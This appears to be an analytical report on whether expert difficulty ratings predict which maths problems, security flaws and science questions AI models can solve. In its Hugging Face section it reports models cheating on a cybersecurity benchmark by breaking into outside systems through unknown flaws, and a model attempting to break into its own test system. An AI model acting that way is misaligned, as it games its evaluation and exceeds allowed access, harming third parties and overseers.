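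The day after recording the M<sub>23</sub> result, Epoch AI provisionally credited AI with constructing a Hadamard matrix of order 668. This is a grid of 668 rows and 668 columns, filled with 1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Mathematicians conjecture that such grids exist for every multiple of four, and 668 had been the smallest unsettled case since someone constructed one of order 428 in 2005. A researcher at Anthropic credited three people and the company's model Claude with the construction, and Epoch AI said it would revise its own credit if the people had contributed the central ideas.

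A handful of successes can't establish whether models solve problems in the order the tiers predict. A lowest-tier problem was solved before a third-tier one, but the two solutions came from different people using different models. The top-tier example, a knot problem, doesn't add evidence because Epoch AI withdrew it in July after finding that its checking program might miss correct solutions. People and models also share credit for the solutions, and if people steered the model past the hard step, the result doesn't measure how hard the problem is for a model.

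The three board members disagreed about how much a problem's open status reveals about its difficulty. In a commentary in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, Dan Romik calls open status a "strong, honest signal" of difficulty. Bloom was more cautious, noting that mathematicians have often misjudged a problem's difficulty and discovered this only when somebody found a short, elegant proof. Daniel Litt thought that some solutions might already be implicit in the literature. Romik's view is more plausible for this collection than for the whole Erdős catalogue, because contributors to this collection had to know of serious failed attempts.

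### Bloom's choice of 68 Erdős problems

Bloom had criticised the use of his own catalogue as a benchmark, partly because its problems vary widely in difficulty and in how much effort people have put into solving them. In August 2026 he went through the 652 that were still open and chose the ones he thought most difficult and interesting. He included a problem only if a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. The benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, has 68 conjectures from 65 numbered problems, since some have several parts.

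Bloom's choice of 68 problems is a very coarse difficulty forecast. He judged them harder and more interesting than most of the others, but did not rank them against each other. He also didn't follow Erdős's prizes, since his list includes many problems with large prizes and many with none, and leaves out some that had large prizes. He describes the list as very personal and subjective, and admits to favouring topics he likes. Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different. One new idea about those sets could conceivably solve all seven, so the list provides fewer than 68 independent tests.

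A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. This removes the risk of a lenient grader. It also lets a model get credit for showing that a conjecture is false, which the programs in Epoch AI's other collection do not. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the other four models, two earlier ones from OpenAI and two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable, solved none. GPT-6 Astra also disproved a third conjecture in that run, but this cost $405, over the $300 limit.

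They then gave GPT-6 Astra further attempts, often with more money, and it solved five conjectures in all. These attempts didn't follow a fixed protocol, but they provide a rough measurement of how hard each conjecture is for a particular model, which unsolved problems otherwise lack.

| Conjecture | Result | Attempts that succeeded | Cheapest success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74, on graphs that are nearly bipartite | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 |
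| 126, on the primes that divide sums | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 |
| 1, on sets whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 |
| 548, on finding trees inside graphs | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571, on how many edges a graph can have | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others, with two to five attempts each | Unsolved | 0 of 172 | |

Bloom's forecast held for most of the list, at least for this model and these budgets. But GPT-6 Astra solved problem 74 every time. The model's elementary argument removes a few edges at a time until two colours are enough for the graph, then puts the edges back while using a third colour sparingly. Adamczewski and Bloom had warned that some of the problems might have surprisingly simple solutions.

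Two of the five conjectures turned out to be false, which suggests one way that experts can misjudge difficulty. In problem 1, which dates from 1931, Erdős conjectured that a set of *n* whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums must contain a number at least as large as some fixed fraction of 2<sup>*n*</sup>. In problem 74, too, Erdős and his co-authors had suspected the opposite of what GPT-6 Astra found. People who believe a conjecture spend their time trying to prove it. If it is false, their failures are no evidence that a counterexample would be hard to find.

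Bloom judged how hard the mathematics was, but the models also had to write it as a computer-checked proof in Lean. Earlier in 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the written proof was 18 pages long and a later Lean version was 1.2 million lines, mainly because it needed a deep theorem that Lean's library lacked. With a $300 limit, a model could have the right idea for such a problem and still score nothing. A failure on one of the 68 problems may therefore reflect gaps in Lean's library, which Bloom was not trying to forecast.

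### Were the chosen problems harder than the others?

Bloom's list can be compared with Erdős problems that nobody had selected for difficulty. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran a Google DeepMind system on all 353 statements of open Erdős problems then available in Lean. It solved nine, or 2.5%. GPT-6 Astra solved 2.9% of Bloom's list within the budget, so at first sight his problems were no harder than the rest.

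However, the comparison can't support that conclusion. The numbers are small, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 1% to 5% for the 353 statements and 0.4% to 10% for the 68. The systems were also different. Tsoukalas and colleagues, who published in May, used agents built on Gemini 3.1 Pro and assisted by the specialised prover AlphaProof. GPT-6 Astra was a newer model, and a stronger model can get the same score on harder problems. The budgets were similar, since the Google system cost a few hundred dollars per problem.

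The four models' scores of zero don't prove that the list was hard. A model with a 2.5% chance of solving each conjecture would fail all 68 about 18% of the time. Four zeros are better evidence than one, but the models attempted the same conjectures and probably share many weaknesses.

The two studies also counted successes differently. The 353 statements included separate parts of problems, as well as stronger and weaker variants. Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine solved statements came from seven problems, of which the Google system had unambiguously resolved four. The choice of statement matters in Problem 138, for example, which concerns the van der Waerden numbers *W*(*k*). These measure how long a list of consecutive numbers must be to guarantee that, however it is coloured with two colours, it contains *k* evenly spaced numbers of one colour. The Google system proved that the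 gap between consecutive van der Waerden numbers grows without limit. Bloom's list includes a different question from the same entry, whether the *k*th root of *W*(*k*) grows without limit, which GPT-6 Astra didn't solve.

Bloom also chose his problems after months of AI work on the catalogue, so he excluded any that AI had already solved. He estimates that AI had solved three to five problems of similar calibre by then, including the unit distance problem. Leaving those out would make his list look harder for AI than one he might have drawn up a year earlier.

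A much better test would be to run GPT-6 Astra, with the same tools and budget, on a random sample of the nearly 590 open problems that Bloom passed over. If it solved 10% of those and only 3% of the ones he chose, that would be good evidence that he can recognise problems that are hard for models. The evaluators would first have to check the literature for existing solutions, which would otherwise inflate the score on the obscure problems.

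### The October results

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) page shows that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October, two months after the benchmark's launch. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, released on 6 October. An unreleased OpenAI model had produced results on 372 open problems, using on average the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking.

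*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. The 372 results amount to a success rate of about 9%, although only 63% of them are full solutions and another 27% cover special cases. The solve rate on Bloom's list was higher, at 25%, but that list is small and widely publicised, and the figure includes everyone's attempts.

The release allows a rough check of whether more important problems are harder for a model. According to Leech and colleagues, the results cover 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems had ranked as the most important in mathematics. Even if OpenAI tried all 500, the model had some success on 18% of them, compared with no more than about 8% of the other 3,500 or so. It therefore had some success at least twice as often on the problems ranked as most important.

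One possible reason is that OpenAI spent more on famous problems. It says that one of the best-known results did not come from its standard procedure. Famous problems also tend to have a large literature of partial results for a model to build on, whereas obscure ones may have none. The ranking was made by AI systems, so it doesn't test expert judgment, but it does suggest that notability tiers like Epoch AI's are a poor substitute for difficulty ratings.

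Experts have also tried to forecast which kinds of mathematics would be hard for AI. In his mid-2026 commentary on the Open Problems collection, Romik predicted at least one dramatic new AI result within a year, and one soon followed. He also expected that, for at least a year, any AI breakthroughs would have fairly short proofs and would mostly be counterexamples or rare mathematical objects. This seemed reasonable after the unit distance result, which was a counterexample.

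Romik's prediction was wrong by October. Leech and colleagues found that only 78 of the 372 results (21%) were counterexamples. One of the most important results was a 199-page proof, checked in Lean, that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Romik was a specialist who knew both the problems and the recent AI results, yet long general proofs became feasible for AI far sooner than he expected.

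### Problems with unpublished solutions

Some mathematicians have tried to preserve the main advantage of unsolved problems, that the answers can't leak, while retaining some evidence of difficulty. The First Proof project uses questions that came up in its contributors' own research. The contributors have already answered them with short proofs, which they keep private until after the test, so every question is known to be solvable.

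*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid and Srivastava, 2026) describes a test of ten such problems from a broad range of fields, with results published in June. The organisers ran four AI systems themselves. Thirty expert referees graded the 39 submissions, two or three to each, without knowing who had written them. They used a scale like a journal's, from flawless through minor and major revisions to rejected, and considered novelty, clarity and citations as well as correctness. Seven of the ten problems had at least one submission that received a passing grade. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that the best model got six or seven basically right.

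These systems did far better than the five later models did on Bloom's list, where only 2 of 68 conjectures were solved within the budget. An expert would have predicted this order, because a question that one researcher answered with a short proof should usually be easier than one that many researchers have failed to answer for decades. The gap is too large to be due to chance, but the different formats may explain part of it. First Proof accepted ordinary written proofs and let referees ask for revisions, while a submission to FrontierMath Erdős had to pass a computer check.

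The evidence about the relative difficulty of First Proof's ten problems is much weaker. A contributor's proof shows that one specialist could solve the problem, but that specialist may have spent a week or a year on it and may have had years of experience with similar questions. Contributors who know the short proof are also likely to underestimate how long someone else would need to find it. They could record how long they worked on each problem and which approaches failed, ideally while still working on it. The organisers could then compare those records with the referees' grades.

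## Do severity and difficulty ratings predict what models can do in cybersecurity?

A security flaw is a mistake in a system that lets an attacker do something the system should prevent, such as read private files. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) provides severity scores for almost all known flaws. These scores mostly measure how much harm a flaw could cause, not how hard it is to exploit, so they don't give evaluators difficulty forecasts for this huge set of real tasks. A few newer ratings are meant to measure difficulty, and there is some evidence that they predict what models can do.

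### What a severity score combines

The most widely used severity scores follow the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by FIRST, an association of security response teams. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document*, the main score usually comes from the organisation that maintains the flawed product, or from a third party acting on its behalf. A flaw can be scored only after someone discovers it, but the score can still predate any model's attempt to exploit it.

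In version 3.1, the analyst chooses values for eight metrics. Three describe the harm an attack could do, by exposing data, altering it or making the system unavailable. Four describe how exploitable the flaw is: how remote the attacker can be, what access they need beforehand, whether another person has to do something (such as open a file), and attack complexity. Complexity is low if the attack works reliably, and high if it depends on conditions the attacker can't control. The last metric, scope, records whether the damage can spread past the flawed component's security boundary. If it can't, the formula has two parts:

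$$\text{Impact} = 6.42 \times \big[1-(1-C)(1-I)(1-A)\big]$$

$$\text{Exploitability} = 8.22 \times V \times K \times P \times U$$

*C*, *I* and *A* stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and each is 0.56 for a high loss, 0.22 for a low one and 0 for none. *V* stands for the attack's remoteness, *K* for its complexity, *P* for the prior access it needs and *U* for other people's involvement. The score is the sum of the two parts, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10, except that a flaw with no impact scores 0.

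Some flaws can be exploited over the internet without an account or anyone's help. If such a flaw causes a high loss of all three kinds, its impact is 5.87. *V*, *P* and *U* are each 0.85, so its exploitability is 3.89 at low complexity (*K* = 0.77) and 2.22 at high complexity (*K* = 0.44). The table compares these two versions with two extreme cases.

| Flaw | Impact | Exploitability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
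| Full impact, low complexity | 5.87 | 3.89 | 9.8 (critical) |
| Full impact, high complexity | 5.87 | 2.22 | 8.1 (high) |
| Full impact, with all four exploitability metrics at their most restrictive | 5.87 | 0.12 | 6.0 (medium) |
| Smallest possible impact, with all four at their least restrictive | 1.41 | 3.89 | 5.3 (medium) |

Raising complexity from low to high lowers the score by only 1.7 points. In the third case, the attacker needs physical access to the machine, existing administrator access and another person's help, and must also overcome high complexity. That flaw still ranks above one that anyone on the internet could exploit to do slight damage.

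The severity formula also gives lower scores to harder attacks. A high-complexity flaw whose damage stays within the vulnerable component's boundary can score at most 8.1, below the 9.0 needed for a critical rating. A critical rating is therefore no evidence that a flaw was hard for a model to exploit, and may suggest that it was fairly easy.

Even the exploitability metrics have little to do with skill. Three of the four concern access or other people's actions. FIRST gives remote attacks a higher score because more people could carry them out. The fourth, attack complexity, comes closest to measuring difficulty, but it has only two values, and a "high" rating implies some extra effort without showing how much. An attack that works every time counts as low complexity even if devising it takes great expertise.

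The score also leaves out the work of finding the flaw, because analysts must assume that the attacker already knows about it. Finding it can be a large part of the job. *CVE-Bench* (2025) tested three AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own, on real flaws in web applications. Success rates reached 13% when the agents had to find the flaw themselves and 25% when they started with information about it. The comparison is rough, since one agent unexpectedly did better without the information.

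Version 4, released in November 2023, moves further from measuring difficulty. It narrows attack complexity to the security defences an attacker must get around, and adds a metric called attack requirements for other conditions, such as lucky timing. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) specifies that complexity "does not relate to the amount of time or attempts" an attacker would need. FIRST also dropped the formula. Instead, it sorted 15 million combinations of metric values into 270 groups, asked experts to compare the groups, and turned the resulting order into scores. The high-complexity flaw from the example now scores 9.2, assuming it harms no other system. Since the scale stops at 10, the low-complexity version can score at most 0.8 points higher.

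CVSS can still be a good measure of severity. Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, had 12 members of the committee that maintains CVSS compare 66 combinations of metric values that together describe 90% of the flaws in NVD. The version 3 scores differed by an average of only 0.13 points from a set of scores that fully agreed with the experts' combined judgments. Because the experts were judging their own system, the result shows only that the formula captures what they mean by severity, which is mainly harm.

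### How far raters disagree

People often enter different values into the CVSS formula for the same flaw. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to score four flaws each. For a flaw in the Chrome browser, about 70% of raters thought the attack came over the network and 30% thought it was local. For one in Adobe Acrobat, about 60% chose local and 40% chose network. This choice changes the score from 8.8 for network to 7.8 for local if the flaw has full impact and low complexity and the victim only has to open something.

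Raters also disagree with their own earlier ratings. Nine months later, 59 of the participants each rescored the four flaws they had scored before, and 68% of them changed at least one severity rating. The share of individual ratings that changed could be much lower, because someone with a 25% chance of changing each rating would change at least one of the four about 68% of the time.

These results probably overstate how much people disagree about ordinary flaws, because Wunder and colleagues deliberately chose contentious metrics and flaws. They left out attack complexity, the metric closest to difficulty, because it depends too much on details of the affected system, so their study doesn't show how consistently people judge it. They also describe an earlier survey by Holm and Afridi that used mostly randomly chosen flaws. In that survey, 38% of the evaluations gave a flaw a different severity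 level from NVD's.

NVD's comparisons with other organisations do include complexity. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Zscaler, Inc. as of 10/11/2025* (2025) covers 28 flaws scored by Zscaler, a security company. NVD's analysts agreed with 164 of Zscaler's 224 metric values (73%). For one flaw, Zscaler rated the complexity high, but the NVD analyst found nothing to justify that and rated it low. They also disagreed about the access an attacker would need, and those two differences alone change the score by about 1.1 points. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VulDB as of 08/22/2025* (2025) shows lower agreement with VulDB, a separate vulnerability database, at 195 of 320 values (61%).

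### Severity and AI success

There seems to be no published study of whether severity scores, or the separate exploitability ratings that some vendors give, predict which flaws AI systems can exploit. Evaluators who use severity as a stand-in for difficulty are therefore relying on an untested assumption, and the severity formula gives them reasons to doubt it.

A simple correlation between scores and success would be hard to interpret. If agents exploited fewer critical flaws than medium ones, the reason might be that the critical flaws were in browsers and operating systems, which have strong defences, while the medium ones were in small web applications. Flaws can also get the same total score for different reasons. The high-complexity flaw in the example scores 8.1, but so does a low-complexity flaw that requires an ordinary user account and lets an attacker read and alter data but not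 shut anything down.

A better test would compare flaws that have the same impact and require the same access but differ in attack complexity. If the complexity rating reflects how hard a flaw is for models to exploit, they should succeed more often on the low-complexity flaws, which have the higher severity scores. Each flaw would need several independent ratings, because with only one, a wrong choice between "low" and "high" would put the flaw in the wrong group.

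### Flaws that AI systems discover

Vendors such as Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, have graded flaws that AI systems found in their products, using a process similar to the one for flaws that people report. *Narratives Mislead* (2026) describes how vendors use a report to reproduce the flaw and assign a severity. On Huntr, a platform for such reports, the agreed CVSS severity values appear with the published report.

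A severity rating from the software's vendor adds useful evidence. The vendor confirms that the flaw is real by reproducing it. This matters because a model can write a convincing report of a flaw that doesn't exist. The vendor also knows how people use the software and what an attacker could reach through it. An AI company that rated its own model's discoveries would have an interest in calling them serious.

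But the vendor grades a flaw's severity after the model has found it, with an explanation of the flaw in hand, so the grade can't serve as a forecast. If a model proposes the grade first, the vendor's judgment may not be fully independent either. The vendor also grades only the flaws the model found, so the grades don't show how many it missed. If a model finds 20 flaws in a browser and the vendor grades 12 of them as high severity, the model may have found most of the browser's high-severity flaws, if there were 15, or missed nearly all of them, if there were 500, and nobody knows which number is closer to the truth.

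An increase in the number of severe flaws found also doesn't show that models are finding flaws that are harder to detect. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) cites a large increase in the number of high and critical flaws disclosed and patched as a sign that the strongest models are mainly helping defenders. The increase is good evidence that the models are useful, but the count also rises when people spend more on searching.

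Vendors could use their severity grades more like forecasts by testing models on flaws they have graded but not yet made public. A model would search the unpatched software without seeing the grades, and the vendor would count how many of the known flaws it found at each level. This would supply the missing total of known flaws at each level and rule out memorised solutions. The grades would still measure harm rather than difficulty, so the vendor's analysts could separately estimate how long a specialist would need to find each flaw.

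### DeepMind's four difficulty levels

Ratings designed to measure difficulty have been better predictors. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 2.0 Flash experimental on 50 challenges covering different stages of a cyberattack. They developed the challenges with outside organisations and didn't base them on public ones, so the model is unlikely to have memorised solutions.

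| Level | Challenges | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Strawman | 2 | 2 (100%) |
| Easy | 8 | 6 (75%) |
| Medium | 28 | 4 (14%) |
| Hard | 12 | 0 (0%) |

The model solved 12 challenges, including eight of the ten in the lowest two levels. If its successes were unrelated to the levels, it would solve eight or more of those ten only about once in 29,000 tries. This is strong evidence that the levels reflect something that made the challenges harder for the model.

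The evidence for a difference between medium and hard is much weaker. The model solved only four of the 40 challenges in those two levels. All four were medium, which would happen about 22% of the time if the successes were distributed at random. The levels separate the easy challenges from the rest, but results from a model this weak can't show whether the hard challenges are harder than the medium ones.

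Luck doesn't seem to explain the challenges that the model solved. It made 1,270 attempts, about 25 per challenge, and succeeded on 209. If the attempts were spread evenly across challenges, it succeeded about two-thirds of the time on the challenges it solved at least once.

Task type could still explain part of the pattern. The benchmark covers skills ranging from gathering intelligence to developing malware, and if one difficulty level contained more of the types of task that Gemini was bad at, the solve rates would reflect task type as well as difficulty. Comparing levels within each type would help separate the two effects, although with only 50 challenges the groups would be tiny.

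### First solve times

Solve times from hacking contests are an alternative to expert difficulty ratings. Teams race to solve security challenges, and the organisers can record when each team succeeds. Cybench, a benchmark made from contest challenges, measures difficulty by the time the first team took to solve each one. The teams were trying to win, so nobody's view of what is hard for AI influenced the times. Future times may be less independent of AI, because the time of a team that uses an AI agent will partly measure the agent's ability.

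A first solve time is the fastest result among all the teams, so it depends heavily on how many take part. Suppose each team has a 1% chance of solving a challenge within an hour. With 300 teams, there is a 95% chance that at least one will solve it in that time, but with 30 teams the chance is only 26%. The same challenge would therefore look much harder in the smaller contest. If the time is measured from the challenge's release, it also depends on whether the best teams try that challenge first or last.

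First-solve times are easier to compare within a contest than between contests. They are also a poor guide to how long an ordinary professional would need, because the first team to finish may include someone who has seen a similar flaw before. The share of teams that solved the challenge would be a useful second measure, since one exceptional result affects it less.

### Difficulty scores from an evaluation company

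Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, has developed a difficulty scoring system called SOLVE. It reports that leading AI developers have used SOLVE for about 18 months to score challenges that involve finding and exploiting flaws. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* extends the system to whole operations and adds gathering intelligence, avoiding detection, deceiving people and planning to the abilities it covers.

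The people who write an evaluation rate how difficult it would be for humans, not models, before any AI system attempts it. A score below 4 means a newcomer to security research could solve the challenge. A score of 4 to 6.9 requires an experienced researcher, 7 to 8.9 an expert, and 9 or above top skills. These boundaries match the CVSS severity levels, which could mislead readers because a CVSS score of 9 often means the attack is easy.

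To score an operation, the authors divide it into steps and rate the abilities that each step needs, using tables that describe in words what each number means. They then combine the ratings:

$$\text{step score} = \ln\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{c_i} - (n-1)\Big)$$

Here *c<sub>i</sub>* is the rating for one ability and *n* is the number of abilities. The most demanding ability largely determines the result. A step rated 3.0 for exploiting a flaw and 1.9 for avoiding detection scores 3.2, while a step with two ratings of 3.0 scores 3.7. The same formula combines the step scores into a total, and a fifth of the planning score is then added.

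The formula makes sense if each extra point means about 2.7 times as much work, because adding the exponentials then adds up the work. A long chain of easy steps can therefore be moderately hard. Irregular applied SOLVE+ to a published ten-step re-enactment of operations by APT29, a hacking group widely linked to Russian intelligence. The hardest step scored 3.4, within the range for newcomers, but the whole operation scored 5.4. This implies that a model that can do every step separately should still fail more often on the full operation, which an evaluator could test.

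The method has some good safeguards. Raters assign scores before the results come in, the tables limit how differently two people can interpret a number, and a colleague reviews the scores before Irregular launches an evaluation of this type. But the raters wrote the challenges themselves, so the challenges may look easier to them than they are. Irregular also has a commercial interest in its scores appearing accurate. Evidence from outside the company would be more convincing, such as how long security researchers take on a sample of the challenges, alongside models' solve rates at each level.

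Difficulty is harder to forecast in Irregular's newer benchmark, *FrontierCyber*, where a model attacks a real system, such as a phone or a database, in which nobody has planted a flaw. Before any model runs, the company predicts how hard each challenge will be and sorts the challenges into four bands from easy to elite. It bases its predictions on factors such as how closely people have examined the code, how often they have found flaws in it and how strong the defences are. A challenge may have no known solution, so when a model fails, the challenge may have been too hard for it or impossible.

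After the runs, Irregular adjusts its difficulty estimates to reflect how the models performed. This is reasonable for measuring later models, but only the original estimates can be used to test whether its experts judged difficulty correctly. In its first announcement, Irregular reported that models had solved some challenges and made partial progress on others, and promised a fuller report with results. Solve rates for each of the original difficulty bands would show how accurate the estimates were.

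### The Hugging Face break-in

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI reported that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The models were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark and used at least three previously unknown flaws in the two companies' systems. The next day, Epoch AI argued that earlier expert assessments and benchmarks had shown that such models could carry out this kind of attack, although the details would have been hard to predict.

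The most relevant evidence came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 could consistently take over the institute's realistic simulation of a company network, an attack it estimated would take human experts several working days. In Irregular's tests on FrontierCyber, GPT-5.6 Sol had also found several previously unknown flaws in real products, including widely used software. These results are good evidence that the ability was visible beforehand.

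They are weaker evidence that anyone can forecast such events. Epoch AI made its argument after the break-in, when it was easy to see which tests had been relevant, and cited no probability recorded in advance. It also relied mainly on what these particular models had already done. GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos were far above the earlier trend on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, so extrapolating from previous models would have underestimated them.

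Difficulty ratings also cover only what a model can do, while this incident depended on what the models tried to do as well. There had been a hint of that too in the UK institute's testing, when a model given an accidentally impossible challenge tried to get into the testing system itself.

A fair test would require experts to rate real systems in advance, on the same scale they use for simulated ones. If they had rated breaking into Hugging Face as easier than simulated attacks that GPT-5.6 Sol could already complete, the break-in would have supported their ratings.

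## What do expert-written science questions show?

Developers of science benchmarks check that a question is hard mainly by asking people to attempt or rate it, or by giving it to existing AI models and keeping it only if the models fail. GPQA, a widely used set of graduate-level questions, relies on people, while Humanity's Last Exam relies mainly on models.

### GPQA

GPQA has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. Specialists wrote them to be "Google-proof", meaning that a clever outsider couldn't find the answers by searching. According to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), specialists with or working towards a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after adjusting for mistakes identified later. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, although they could use the web and spent over 30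 minutes on average. Guessing gives 25%, so they would score 34% if they knew 12% of the answers and guessed the rest.

These results measure how hard the questions are for people and are not forecasts. The gap between the two groups mainly shows that the questions require specialist knowledge, which a model trained on a wide range of text may already have.

Developers usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both specialist checkers got right and most of the outsiders got wrong. This selection makes the answer keys more trustworthy, because two specialists who were only guessing would both match the key just one time in 16. But it also means that people's results are nearly the same for every Diamond question, so those results can't predict which questions a model will fail, though difficulty ratings from specialists might.

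There seems to be no published comparison of specialists' difficulty estimates for individual GPQA questions with models' results. The best models now get nearly all the Diamond questions right, but a comparison could use weaker models, though not very weak ones. GPT-4 scored 39% when GPQA came out, and if it guessed on every question it couldn't answer, about half of its correct answers were luck. A model that scores 70% would leave about 60 failures to compare with the estimates, and few of its correct answers would be lucky guesses. A model that scores 95% fails only about ten questions, but any of those that specialists had rated as easy would be the first to check for wrong answer keys.

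### How Humanity's Last Exam chose its questions

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, on subjects from mathematics to classical ballet. When a contributor proposed a question, software first tested it on several leading models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. A question with a short written answer went forward only if every model failed it. A multiple-choice question went forward if at most one model answered correctly, since that model might have guessed. The organisers logged over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions reached human review.

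"Hard" therefore means that a few models from 2024 failed the question. Reviewers with graduate degrees later scored the questions from 0 to 5, but their scores can't serve as difficulty forecasts because the reviewers knew that models had already failed these questions, and the scale mixed difficulty with how well the question was written. The instructions allowed questions below graduate level if the models had got them wrong, so some questions may be easy for many people.

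The first scores on the exam were low partly because of this filter. GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%, but both models had been used to select the questions. o3-mini's score of 13.4% on the questions without images is more informative because that model had not been used in the selection.

### The Stanford analysis

Nobody forecast how difficult the exam's questions would be, but models' answers can show whether the same questions are hard for every model. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson of Stanford University gave 37 models the 513 multiple-choice questions that have no images. They dropped eight models with too many missing answers, then 85 questions that all the remaining models failed. For the other 428, they fitted a logistic item response model that gives each question a difficulty (*b*) and a sharpness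 (*a*).

They conclude that the questions measure one general ability, and that separate scores for chemistry, mathematics and so on add very little. Their main evidence is a statistic called McDonald's omega, which is meant to show how much of the variation comes from a shared ability:

$$\omega_h = \frac{\left(\sum \lambda_j\right)^2}{\left(\sum \lambda_j\right)^2 + \sum \left(1-\lambda_j^2\right)}$$

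Here λ<sub>j</sub> is how strongly question *j* depends on the shared ability, from 0 to 1. The result was 0.998, but this is much weaker evidence than it looks. The formula has no term for a second ability, so it couldn't have detected one. With hundreds of questions, it also gives a high value even if each question depends only weakly on the shared ability. If every λ were 0.3, the shared ability would explain just 9% of the variation in each question's results, but ω<sub>h</sub> would still be 0.98.

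Sharma and colleagues' other tests are more useful. After they adjusted for general ability, pairs of questions from the same subject were no more alike in which models solved them than pairs from different subjects. Models' abilities in the four largest subjects also correlated with their overall ability at 0.81 to 0.87, although the overall figure includes the same questions, which raises the correlation. The sample ranged from small models such as Mistral-7B to Claude Opus 4.7, and such large gaps in overall ability may have hidden real differences between subjects. The average score was 17%, about what guessing would give on a question with six options, so many correct answers may have been luck.

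The finding about precision is easier to accept. A question measures a model's ability most precisely when the model has a roughly even chance of solving it. Precision was highest at an ability of −0.35 and fell substantially above 0, where the strongest models were. These questions are therefore better at distinguishing middling models than at ranking the best ones.

The 85 questions that every model failed can't help to rank models either, and some of them may have wrong answer keys.

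### How many of the exam's answers are wrong?

The exam's reviewers didn't have to verify solutions that would take more than five minutes to check. Phan and colleagues later estimated the error rate by having experts check samples of questions and letting the original authors reply. FutureHouse, a research organisation, independently audited the chemistry and biology questions in 2025. Alibaba researchers then checked the whole exam for *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), and a team led from Yale University checked some of the physics questions for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The title of FutureHouse's audit, which the Yale paper cites, gives the figure in the table.

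| Auditors | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Phan and colleagues | A sample of 200 from all subjects | Experts disputed 15.4% |
| Phan and colleagues | A biology, chemistry and health subset | Experts disputed about 18% |
| FutureHouse | Chemistry and biology | About 30% of answers likely wrong |
| Zhai and colleagues | Biology and medicine, excluding questions that passed the first check | 38% of answers wrong |
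| Zhai and colleagues | Chemistry, with the same exclusion | 33% of answers wrong or uncertain |
| Ansari and colleagues | 98 physics questions that GPT-5.6 Sol always failed | 88% had a faulty question or answer |

The chemistry and biology estimates are closer than they appear. Phan and colleagues' 18% rises to 25% if one dissenting reviewer is enough to count an answer as disputed, a rule they describe as close to the outside audit's. The Alibaba figures leave out the questions that passed the first check, which made up 27% of the whole exam. If that share was the same in each subject, about 28% of all biology and medicine answers and at most 24% of all chemistry answers were wrong. Between a fifth and a third of the biology answers were probably wrong or open to serious dispute.

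Zhai and colleagues accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. Not all the revised questions had wrong answers, since some revisions only fixed the worked solution or the formatting. They ran leading models eight times on each question and used the results as evidence, so their corrections weren't fully independent of the models' answers. On the corrected exam, GPT-5.2's score rose from 33% to 43%.

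The physics audit suggests that failure by a strong model can be a very bad guide to difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at 98 of the 202 text-only physics questions. Physicists in the relevant subfields found that 86 of these had a faulty question or answer, that the grader had rejected correct answers to another four, and that the model was wrong on only the remaining eight. The same audit procedure found 18 faulty questions in a set of 100 undergraduate exercises. Mistakes are easier to make in advanced questions, but the exam's filter also selects for wrong answer keys, because a model that solves such a question correctly is marked wrong.

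After Ansari and colleagues excluded the 86 faulty questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the physics questions rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Removing any 86 questions that the model always fails should raise its score to about 82%, even if the questions were sound, so the corrected score is valid only if the physicists were right to call them faulty. The physicists could see the model's answers, which may have influenced them. They also didn't check the questions that the model had passed, but this probably matters less. If ten of those were faulty and the model had matched their wrong answer keys, removing them would lower the corrected score only to about 77%.

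### Questions that specialists graded for difficulty

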